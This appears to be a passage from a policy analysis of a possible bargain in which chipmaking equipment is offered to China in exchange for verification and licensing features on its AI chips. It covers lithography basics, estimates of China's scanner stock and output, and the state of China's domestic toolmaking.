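# Offering China Chipmaking Equipment in Return for Governance Features on Its AI Chips

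## What would be traded, and why would anyone propose it?

AI accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models. China makes its own, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known, but the factories that produce them (fabs) depend heavily on scanners from the Netherlands and Japan and on etching and deposition tools from the United States and Japan. Since 2018 the United States has tightened controls on exporting these machines to China and pressed its allies to do the same.

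One possible bargain would loosen some of those controls so that China could get certain machines, or help running the ones it already has. In return, Chinese designers would build governance features into their accelerators, meaning functions that let outsiders check where a chip is and what it has computed, or limit how much it can compute. Outsiders currently have no such means of checking or limiting Chinese chips. No government or author appears to have proposed exactly this trade, although each side of it has its own literature.

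### How a fab prints a chip

A fab builds chips on a silicon wafer, a disc usually 30 cm across, one layer at a time. For each layer, a deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or other material. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a scanner projects a pattern onto it from a master plate called a mask. A liquid then washes away the resist that the light has altered, leaving parts of the film bare. An etching tool cuts away those parts, usually with a plasma. Measuring tools check that the lines have the right width and line up with the layer below, and the fab starts on the next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds and, with cleaning and polishing in between, more than a thousand steps.

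How small the pattern can be depends mostly on the scanner. Engineers use a simple formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ combines all the other process factors and cannot physically fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

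The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Immersion DUV scanners also hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, from below 1 without water. The formula then gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, so the lines can be no closer than about 72 nm, centre to centre. In practice, fabs achieve a little under 80 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light with an aperture of 0.33, for which the formula gives about 10 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners.

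The tightest wiring on a "7 nm" chip (the name is a label, not a measurement) has a spacing of about 40 nm, which is too fine for an immersion scanner to print in a single exposure. Fabs get around this limit with multiple patterning, which builds one layer in several rounds of work. In the simplest version, the fab splits the pattern over two masks, prints and etches every second line, and then prints and etches the lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or neighbouring lines touch. Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints a line, deposits a film over it, etches the film away everywhere except on the line's two sides, and then removes the line itself. The two thin walls that remain serve as the template for the layer. Doing this once turns a spacing of 80 nm into 40 nm, and doing it twice gives 20 nm.

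A fab without EUV can make advanced chips by patterning repeatedly with DUV light, and China has done it. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* describes a flagship Huawei chip that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced on its 7 nm process. No EUV scanner has ever gone to China, so SMIC must have used this method.

Each extra round adds to the cost, though, because it takes up time on the tools and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra step ruined one chip in a thousand, a hundred extra steps would ruin nearly one in ten. Most of the extra steps are etching and deposition, which matters for the bargain because a fab with plenty of scanners but too few etching tools could not make much use of the scanners.

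### What China would add to its chips

Researchers call these governance features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how the main ones would work.

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Suppose Huawei's customer declares that 10,000 accelerators sit in a data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in that province receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 km away. If the owner had moved the chips 3,000 km away, a reply over fibre would take at least 30 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow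 the area down. An outsider would therefore learn that the chips had left the region, but delay alone could hardly distinguish a commercial data centre from a military one nearby. The method also fails if the owner can copy the secret key onto another chip, which could then answer from the declared address.

Attestation is a signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, the software on it, or what it has run. Suppose a Chinese developer claims to have trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which an American executive order (since revoked) required developers to report. Meters on each chip would count the operations and sign the count, and an inspector could add up the signed totals without seeing the model or its data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small auxiliary processor, sealed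 in with the AI chip, that could confirm that the total was under the limit without revealing the exact figure. These checks would miss training on undeclared chips, so O'Gara and colleagues treat the question of which chips took part in a run as a separate thing to verify.

Operating licences would let an outsider restrict the use of a chip as well as gather information about it. The chip runs only while it holds a valid digital licence, which covers a set amount of computing and then expires. Each licence carries the chip's identification number and a serial number of its own, so an operator cannot copy it to another machine or reuse it. If a data centre turned inspectors away, the issuer could withhold the next licence, and the chips would stop or slow down once the current one ran out. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock functions of a processor.

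If Washington alone held the key for signing chip licences, it could switch off Chinese data centres, and it's hard to imagine Beijing agreeing to that. Petrie and colleagues suggest that any change to a chip's rules could require approval from several states. Location checks and attestation would be a smaller concession, since they reveal information without letting anyone switch the chips off.

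A further difficulty is particular to Chinese chips. Most writing on these features assumes that the owner might cheat but the manufacturer is honest. Here the manufacturer would be Chinese too, and a fab that quietly kept copies of the secret keys could use them to sign any statement. Someone would have to watch production or supply part of the hardware.

None of these features is ready to install anywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for technical maturity and found that the ones most useful for verifying a treaty, such as on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, were the least developed. The most cited estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the features,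 starting from security functions that many commercial chips already have. AI chips that China sells in the meantime would not have the features, and few could have them added later.

### Why Washington cannot simply require the features

Export controls work through the seller, because an American firm needs a licence to ship a controlled chip abroad and the government can attach conditions to that licence. Most practical proposals for governance features take this route. Petrie and colleagues recommend that export rules require location verification and tamper protection on some chips. The law firm Steptoe's note *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* mentions plans by Senator Tom Cotton and Congressman Bill Foster for a bill to require verification technology on advanced American chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and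 Grunewald, 2026) surveys methods that US authorities and exporters could put in place within about a year.

When a Chinese company designs an AI chip, a Chinese fab makes it and a Chinese customer buys it, as with Huawei's chips, no American official gets to approve the sale. The United States does claim some authority over such chips, because its rules can cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in breach of those rules and warned that using them would be a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The warning may deter foreign buyers, but it does not add governance features to the chips.

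The same limit appears in research on international agreements. In *Part III* of the study that Petrie and colleagues began, Aarne and Petrie (2025) concede that nothing technical would stop a country with its own chip industry from going back to chips without the features. China would therefore have to be willing to add them.

### What would be on the table

The offer would come in separate pieces, which the sellers could combine or hold back as they liked:

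- New immersion DUV scanners, which print the finest layers that Chinese fabs can print. ASML and Nikon of Japan make them.
- Etching and deposition tools, which multiple patterning uses several times over on a single layer. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the big suppliers.
- Servicing, which means visits and remote help from the maker's engineers, who repair and recalibrate tools already in Chinese fabs.
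- Spare parts, without which a scanner or etching tool sooner or later stops.
- Software upgrades, which can make an installed tool faster or align its layers more accurately.

New machines add capacity. Servicing, parts and software maintain the output of the tools China already has, and can increase it.

China can already buy some of the equipment that would be on offer. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (Egan and Nie, April 2026) reported that allied firms could still sell Chinese buyers older lithography machines capable of producing AI chips, and that ASML and others still serviced tools there. China has little reason to make concessions for equipment it can get anyway. The offer would be worth more if China lost that access, as it would under the MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill under which Washington would press its allies to stop selling and servicing key tools for advanced Chinese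 fabs.

The list excludes EUV scanners. Washington began working with the Dutch government in 2018 to keep them out of China, and that control is probably the firmest of all. EUV would also give China more advanced technology, whereas more immersion scanners would only let it make more of the kind of chip it can make now, at the cost and yield that multiple patterning allows. With EUV, its fabs could print layers in one exposure that now need several, and move on to denser chips. That is a lot to give for chip features that nobody has yet shown can withstand a determined state.

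### The case for the trade, and the worry

Chipmaking tools are appealing as an inducement because China lacks them and only a few firms, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, supply them. GBH's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025) reports that Jarod Wang, who works for a chip design firm in Shenzhen, gave a speech there in which he counted the ban on high-end chipmaking equipment among the industry's main obstacles. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Beijing asked for looser chip controls as part of a trade deal and complained that the curbs kept Chinese firms from making their own AI chips. Huawei, however, claims to have found a way around its lack of advanced tools, though it did not give full details, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils chipmaking plans to rival US*.

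Washington has also shown that it will bargain over export controls. In July 2025 it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many in American security policy dislike this practice. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". A defender of trading chipmaking tools for governance features could answer that a supply of magnets is a commercial benefit, while a way of checking on Chinese AI chips would itself improve security. How persuasive that answer is depends on how well the checks work.

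The main worry is that chipmaking tools keep producing for years after delivery and can make any kind of chip. Egan and Nie point out that AI chips wear out or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so a country that relies on buying them has to keep coming back. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so a machine that makes accelerators with governance features can also make them without those features, or make processors for missiles. Egan and Nie add that Chinese engineers learn from the foreign tools and the people who service them, and use what they learn to build up local expertise. The United States and its allies would therefore be handing over lasting production capacity in exchange for a promise about chips that China has yet to make.

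### Who has discussed it

The chip half of the bargain is older and better developed than the equipment half. CNAS's 2024 report proposed that the Commerce Department promise American chip firms easier exports, possibly including sales to lower-risk customers in China, if they built a specified set of security functions into their chips. This resembles the equipment trade, except that the reward goes to Nvidia and its American competitors, and the features go on their chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for wide export controls, but warn that governments would want extremely high confidence before rolling any back.

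Chipmaking tools are mostly discussed as something to deny. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds export controls on fab equipment in two of them. Both of those proposals also call for controls in the chips, such as licences or verification functions, but their equipment controls are meant to keep tools away from states outside the agreement. This could imply an offer, since a state that joined might expect to be able to buy the tools, but it is far from explicitly offering China immersion scanners in return for redesigning its accelerators.

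Much of this thinking is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) cite the treaty as a bargain that could inspire AI policy, but admit that it has struggled against countries such as North Korea.

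The proposal closest to the tool trade also draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet agreed safeguards. The paper extends the scheme, in a single sentence, to the very advanced equipment needed to make those chips. This is a natural step, since the NPT restricts exports of processing equipment as well as nuclear material. Belfield argues that the scheme would hold because new generations of chips overtake old ones so quickly that buyers cannot usefully stockpile them, and a state that broke the rules would soon fall behind. This argument is weaker for scanners and etching tools, which age far more slowly. Belfield also thinks the agency behind the safeguards would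 more likely consist of American allies without China, given the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage.

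## How much more AI computing power would the tools give China?

Chinese fabs already own several hundred immersion scanners, and making Huawei's AI chips takes only a small part of those scanners' time. In theory, ten more scanners could print enough silicon in about a year to roughly double China's stock of domestically designed AI chips. In practice, output would also depend on other chipmaking tools, memory and yield, and some of these currently seem to be tighter limits than scanners.

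### How many scanners China has

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new think tank in Washington. In September 2026 its researchers Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology, estimated that Chinese-owned fabs had imported about 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that these include about 270 NXT:1980i scanners, 28 of the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i models, and about 45 older machines. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* instead lists the newer machines as 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. Either way, nearly 300 of the scanners are good enough for 7 nm work. The NXT:1980i can align one pattern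 with another to within about 2.5 nm, and multiple patterning depends on that accuracy.

These are imports, and the number of machines running today could be lower because Brown and Khan did not subtract scanners that fabs have since retired or sent abroad. The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026) writes in *Lithography War* that about 350 advanced lithography tools are "in operation", but that is so close to the import total that it may be much the same estimate, described less precisely.

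The count also excludes machines in foreign-owned fabs in China and covers only ASML machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply chain executive who says that most production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines. Leaving out Nikon probably makes little difference, because *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, attributes 90% of all immersion scanner shipments to ASML.

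More than half of the 343 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025. CTS estimates that Chinese fabs bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion, or a little over $70 million each. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so China's share would have been 70% and then 68%. SpaceWar, citing a congressional investigation of the toolmakers, also puts the share at 70% for 2024, up from 26% in 2022. Tom's Hardware warns, however, that nobody can reconstruct the CTS figures from ASML's published accounts, which show only that they are plausible.

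It's less clear whether China is still buying at that pace. Its share of ASML's total system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, though ASML has said some of the 2024 deliveries were old orders delayed by supply problems. But total sales include EUV scanners, which China cannot buy, so its share would fall if other customers bought more of them. CTS puts China's share of immersion scanner shipments at 60 to 70% up to early 2026.

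China bought ten scanners about every six weeks in 2024 and 2025, so an offer of ten would be a real inducement only if the MATCH Act cut off those purchases. In late November 2026, according to @lithos_graphein, the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill and would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China.

### From scanners to chips

A wafer goes through a scanner dozens of times before it is finished, so a fab's output depends on how many exposures its scanners can make and how many each wafer needs:

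good chips per month = (scanners × wafers per hour × running hours ÷ immersion exposures per wafer) × chips per wafer × yield

The part in brackets gives the number of finished wafers, and the rest converts wafers into working chips. SMIC publishes almost none of the inputs, but a sensible estimate of each is possible.

The American Enterprise Institute says the scanners China has been buying process 275 to 330 wafers an hour, with a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year each. A scanner would reach that at 275 wafers an hour if it never stopped. But scanners stop for maintenance, calibration, test wafers and gaps in the flow of work, so suppose each one runs for 500 of the roughly 730 hours in a month.

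A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the same report, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. That adds 12 to 36 passes, so 100 is a fair round number for the total. The number of immersion exposures may be closer to half that, because fabs normally print the coarser layers on older, cheaper scanners. Using 100 therefore understates how many wafers an immersion scanner could process.

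A fab cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which does the computing, is about 665 square millimetres according to outside estimates. About 80 whole dies of that size fit on a 30 cm wafer. Press reports in 2025 put the yield, or the share of dies that work, at around 40% for Huawei's AI chips. The usual yield for a mature process is about 80%.

Ten scanners would then make 1,375,000 exposures a month (10 × 275 × 500), enough for 13,750 wafers, which would carry 1.1 million dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI accelerator in 2025, combines two such dies in one package.

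| Ten extra scanners | 40% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies per month | 440,000 | 880,000 |
| Ascend 910C accelerators per month | 220,000 | 440,000 |
| Ascend 910C accelerators per year | 2.6 million | 5.3 million |
| The same in H100 equivalents | about 2.1 million | about 4.2 million |

The last row compares the chips with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator often used as a unit of computing power. A 910C is rated at about 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, against about 1,000 trillion for an H100. The gap may be wider in use because Huawei's software is less mature.

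CTS's estimate is lower. Lianhe Zaobao reports that, according to CTS, one NXT:1980i could support the production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year in a fab with enough of the other equipment, so ten could support more than a million. That is a minimum, but it is well under half of the 2.6 million in the table. Some of the difference could come from memory, which also uses scanner time, and some from chips that fail after fabrication.

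Either figure is large by Chinese standards. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview with Brown, the co-host Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had around a million H100 equivalents of its own and the United States had more than 30 million. He thought Chinese firms could remotely use almost another million in South-East Asian data centres. A million extra 910Cs would be worth about 800,000 H100s, which would increase China's own stock by about 80% in a year and equal less than 3% of the current US stock.

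### Are scanners what holds China back?

All of this assumes that everything else in Chinese chipmaking keeps up with the scanners. Huawei's actual production suggests that it does not.

The American Enterprise Institute cites reported shipments of 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators in 2025. Most of their dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, rather than SMIC, out of a stock produced before US sanctions cut Huawei off. In *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Zafar cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that Huawei might have enough dies for a million 910Cs. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, and more and more of them have to come from Chinese fabs as the TSMC stock runs out.

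If SMIC had to make all 1.6 million dies, at 40% yield it would get 32 good dies per wafer and need 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month. That would take three scanners on the assumptions above, or eight at the more cautious CTS rate. China has imported nearly 300 scanners capable of this work. Even if the three-scanner figure is ten times too low, the whole Ascend programme would need about 30.

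Not all of those scanners are available to make Huawei's AI chips. Memory makers and producers of older kinds of chip own many of them, and SMIC's advanced lines also make processors for Huawei's phones. Even so, the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 machines China bought in 2024 could alone support several million 7 nm-class wafers, far more than Huawei needed for its 2025 shipments. The institute uses this estimate to argue for tighter controls on scanners, but it is also a reason to doubt that scanners are what limits Huawei now.

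Yield is one candidate for the real limit. Going from 40% to 80% would do as much for output as doubling the number of scanners and every other tool in the fab. It's a hard thing to achieve on a chip this large. In the simplest model, defects fall at random across the wafer and one is enough to ruin a die:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die of 6.65 cm², a 40% yield means about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and an 80% yield means about 0.034. To go from 40% to 80%, SMIC would have to cut its defects to about a quarter. At the 0.14 rate, a phone processor of 1 cm² would have a yield of 87%, so a fab can have high yields on phone chips and low yields on accelerators. Designers can reduce the loss by putting spare cores on the die and selling chips in which a few cores have failed.

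SMIC could also try to get more computing power from each wafer by making denser chips. It sold 7 nm chips in 2022 and is now developing a 5 nm process, again without EUV. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has yields as low as 20%. At 20%, each wafer would give half as many good dies of a given size as at 40%, so each die would need twice the computing power for the wafer to provide the same total. The extra patterning would also take more scanner time. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* concludes that China cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and is now making 2 nm chips.

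Better alignment is one way to raise yield, and for that purpose the other parts of the offer could matter more than new scanners. Current rules, which the MATCH Act would tighten, let ASML keep Chinese scanners running but not install upgrades that improve them much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. An upgrade that let SMIC align chip layers more accurately would raise the output of machines it already has.

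### What etching and deposition tools add

The thin-wall version of multiple patterning moves work from the scanner to the etching and deposition tools, though the scanner still makes a few exposures to cut the lines to the right lengths. A fab with plenty of etching and deposition tools can therefore process more wafers with the same scanners.

There is some evidence that a shortage of chipmaking tools other than scanners has held SMIC back. Zafar, citing the CSIS study, reports that SMIC overcame a key bottleneck in its 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other chipmaking tools. If that is right, SMIC had scanner capacity that it could not fully use until those tools arrived.

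Cost gives a rough idea of how much other equipment a scanner needs. Nikkei puts lithography at nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment. Ten scanners at a little over $70 million each cost about $730 million. If lithography made up the same share of a fab's spending, the fab would need $2.2 billion of other tools to make full use of them. The worldwide average includes fabs that use EUV, so a fab that relies on multiple patterning would probably need to spend proportionally more on etching and deposition.

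An offer of scanners alone could therefore help SMIC a little or a lot, depending on what it has managed to buy elsewhere. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a 2019 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called lithography the primary choke point in China's AI chip supply and etching, deposition and process control secondary ones. That judgement covered the whole supply chain, so it doesn't show which tools a particular Chinese fab is short of in a given year.

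### Memory

An accelerator is of little use without fast memory next to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical electrical connections running through the silicon. The United States has barred exports of HBM to China since December 2024, so Huawei has to use its stockpile, get around the ban or buy from Chinese makers.

High-bandwidth memory takes a lot of silicon to make. Outside estimates put the 910C's memory at about 128 gigabytes, which is 64 dies if each die holds 2 gigabytes. If a memory wafer yields 400 good dies, it supplies about six accelerators, whereas a logic wafer at 40% yield supplies 16. China would therefore need more than two memory wafers for every logic wafer. To make the 220,000 accelerators a month in the worked example, it would need about 35,000 memory wafers a month on top of the 13,750 for logic, and it would still have to stack the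 dies without ruining them.

The same tools make both logic and memory chips. Brown and Khan say that the NXT:1980i can make HBM2 and HBM2e, the generations before the HBM3 that Nvidia put in the H100. Memory depends even more on etching and deposition than logic does. It stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which the fab makes by etching a hole dozens of times deeper than it is wide and lining it with very thin films. The fab also makes the connections through an HBM stack by etching holes into the silicon and filling them with copper. An etching tool sold to a Chinese memory maker could help Huawei as much as a scanner sold to SMIC.

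It is hard to say how short of HBM Huawei is now. According to a news agency's summary of the CSIS study, relayed in a forum post by tonyget in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Huawei had stockpiled enough for more than a year of production. That is thin evidence, and the study appeared in early 2025, so a stock of that size would be running out by now unless Huawei has found new supplies. The American Enterprise Institute lists memory as one of three bottlenecks, along with logic dies and packaging (joining the dies and memory into one module), and considers logic the hardest to replicate. Zafar's headline figure of 750,000 accelerators, from dies that could make a million, would fit with Huawei losing about a quarter of its chips in packaging.

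HBM, yield and the supporting tools each seem more likely than scanners to limit Ascend output in 2026, but the public evidence is too patchy to rank the three.

Scanners delivered now might add little to Ascend output next year but a good deal in the 2030s. Brown argues in the ChinaTalk interview that lithography is the hardest part of chipmaking for China to replicate, so if Chinese firms close the other gaps, they will still lack scanners. According to ChinaTalk's summary, importing about 90 machines a year could let China approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. China has a very long way to go, since the American Enterprise Institute puts its current output at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. The forecast also depends on memory, yield and every other tool keeping pace for ten years while TSMC moves on to denser chips. But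 the direction of the argument seems right, and others share the concern. In a report relayed by TrendForce (2025), CNAS saw more risk in China's continued access to older lithography machines, which can already make AI chips at scale, than in its reported EUV prototype.

### Scanners for car chips

Most immersion scanners in China make either memory or chips at 28 nm and similar sizes for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, rather than AI chips. A seller might hope to limit the offer to these uses, and the Dutch government has tried something similar. Ball (2025) told Congress that the Dutch government allowed exports of the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for older kinds of chip, although the same class of machine can also make 7 nm chips. Since September 2024 these sales have needed a Dutch licence, and the government still grants some case by case.

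A new scanner in a car-chip fab can free an old one to make AI chips. The tightest wiring on a 28 nm chip has a spacing of about 90 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Suppose a fab that makes such chips buys one NXT:1980i and moves all the work of an existing NXT:1980i onto it. The existing machine then has 137,500 exposures a month to spare. On the earlier assumptions, that is enough for 1,375 wafers of 7 nm chips, or 44,000 good Ascend dies at 40% yield. AI chip output could rise by as much as if ASML had sold the new scanner directly to an AI chip line.

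Brown and Khan describe several ways a fab could do this. It could upgrade its own production line to a more advanced process. It could move a whole scanner, or important parts of one, to a fab that is not allowed to buy them. Or it could do some of the production steps for a restricted fab, with half-finished wafers sent back and forth between the two. The last would be particularly hard to spot, because the scanner never leaves its declared address.

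There are practical limits. The freed scanner has to be accurate enough for multiple patterning, which probably rules out many of the 45 older machines. Moving a scanner means taking it apart, rebuilding it and recalibrating it, and fabs usually rely on the maker's engineers for this. The first fab may also want to keep both machines, since Chinese demand for ordinary chips is growing too.

However, state ownership makes it easier for fabs to switch. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that most of the big toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned enterprises. Beijing can press such firms to share capacity in a way that Washington could not with private ones. The committee also found that controls on advanced immersion scanners applied only to specific Chinese companies, which leaves many unrestricted fabs that could help.

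The tools could also add AI computing power by increasing the supply of memory. Wccftech's *China's Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML* lists the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which were investing heavily in new production lines, as buyers of DUV scanners. CXMT mainly makes DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks, so a scanner it bought to make laptop memory could end up helping to supply memory for AI accelerators.

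For these reasons, a rule about what each scanner may print would do little to limit the number of AI chips China makes, which depends more on its total number of capable scanners. Sellers would also need to ask for governance features on more than just the accelerators that the new machines produce, since the extra accelerators might be made on machines China bought years ago.

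## Does China still need foreign tools enough to pay for them?

China still needs foreign immersion scanners, because no Chinese machine has yet been shown to do the same job in volume production. That could change between about 2028 and 2031, and Chinese firms already make many of the etching and deposition tools that local fabs buy. Even where China needs foreign tools, Beijing may not want to accept governance features on its AI chips in return. In 2026 it kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese technology companies had ordered and that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

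### Chinese immersion scanners

China's main hope for a domestic immersion scanner is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that was little known before July 2026. A Reuters report published that month in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, described plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first customers would be SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Engineers have joined Aishengna from SMEE, China's established scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei.

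These numbers are small compared with China's imports. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a count of 95 DUV systems imported in 2025, so 20 Chinese machines would be about a fifth as many. Each would probably also process fewer wafers. If a Chinese scanner processed half as many wafers an hour as an ASML one, 20 of them would replace only about ten imports.

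The estimate of one half is a guess, because Aishengna has published no figures for its scanner's speed or overlay (how accurately one pattern lands on another). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the scanner can supposedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier Yuliangsheng machine with the NXT:1950i, which ASML launched in 2008.

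Printing a fine pattern once is much easier than printing it continuously for years. When a fab gets a new kind of scanner, its engineers print test wafers, adjust the other steps to suit the machine, and then run real products long enough to see whether the yield holds up. JP Morgan's analysts wrote of Aishengna that what matters in volume manufacturing is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

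Aishengna's machines are at the start of that process. Reuters reported on 28 July that deliveries were still to come, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said the first five had reached customers. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) treats the machines as still in development and adds that China has yet to catch up with the immersion scanners of the late 2000s. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's scanner since 2025 and hopes to use it on a production line from 2027.

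The dates are somewhat doubtful. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion scanner in 2023, but no fab deployed it, according to Tom's Hardware. The new machines also contain many critical parts from Japan. Supply delays have held output to about five machines in 2026, and Japan could restrict the parts.

UBS, the Swiss bank, expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years of mid-2026, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. It expects no viable Chinese alternative to EUV scanners within a decade. Its analysts looked at patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV scanners.

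Patents are an imperfect guide because they leave out work that a company keeps secret and are weak evidence of whether someone can get thousands of parts to run together reliably. Chinese officials are more optimistic about EUV than UBS is. A prototype in Shenzhen already generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed any wafers. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, though people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic.

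### Etching, deposition and the rest

Chinese firms have done much better with other tools. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026 (*The Economist*, December 2026, republished by the *Hindustan Times*). China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure, 35% of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also gives 35% for 2025, but as a share of the tools that fabs installed, up from about 25% the year before.

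It's not clear why the estimates differ. Some may measure the number of machines and others the amount spent, and Chinese tools tend to be cheaper. Bernstein's figure may also include more purchases by foreign-owned fabs in China.

These figures are averages over very different machines. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 the Chinese-made share was over 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measuring tools and 18% in lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, is now the fifth largest in the world. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

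Market share is a poor guide to how much the most advanced lines use Chinese tools, though. According to a December 2025 Reuters report, which SoylentNews reproduced at length, Naura had deployed etching tools at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. YMTC, which makes flash memory, plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*), but its most advanced memory still depends on foreign tools (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

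In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a chip-design software firm jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking the government to consolidate it, so they had a reason to emphasize its weakness. Still, China would gain little from an offer of ordinary etching tools by now, though it could gain a good deal from etching tools for 7 nm chips.

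### Stockpiles and the half-Chinese rule

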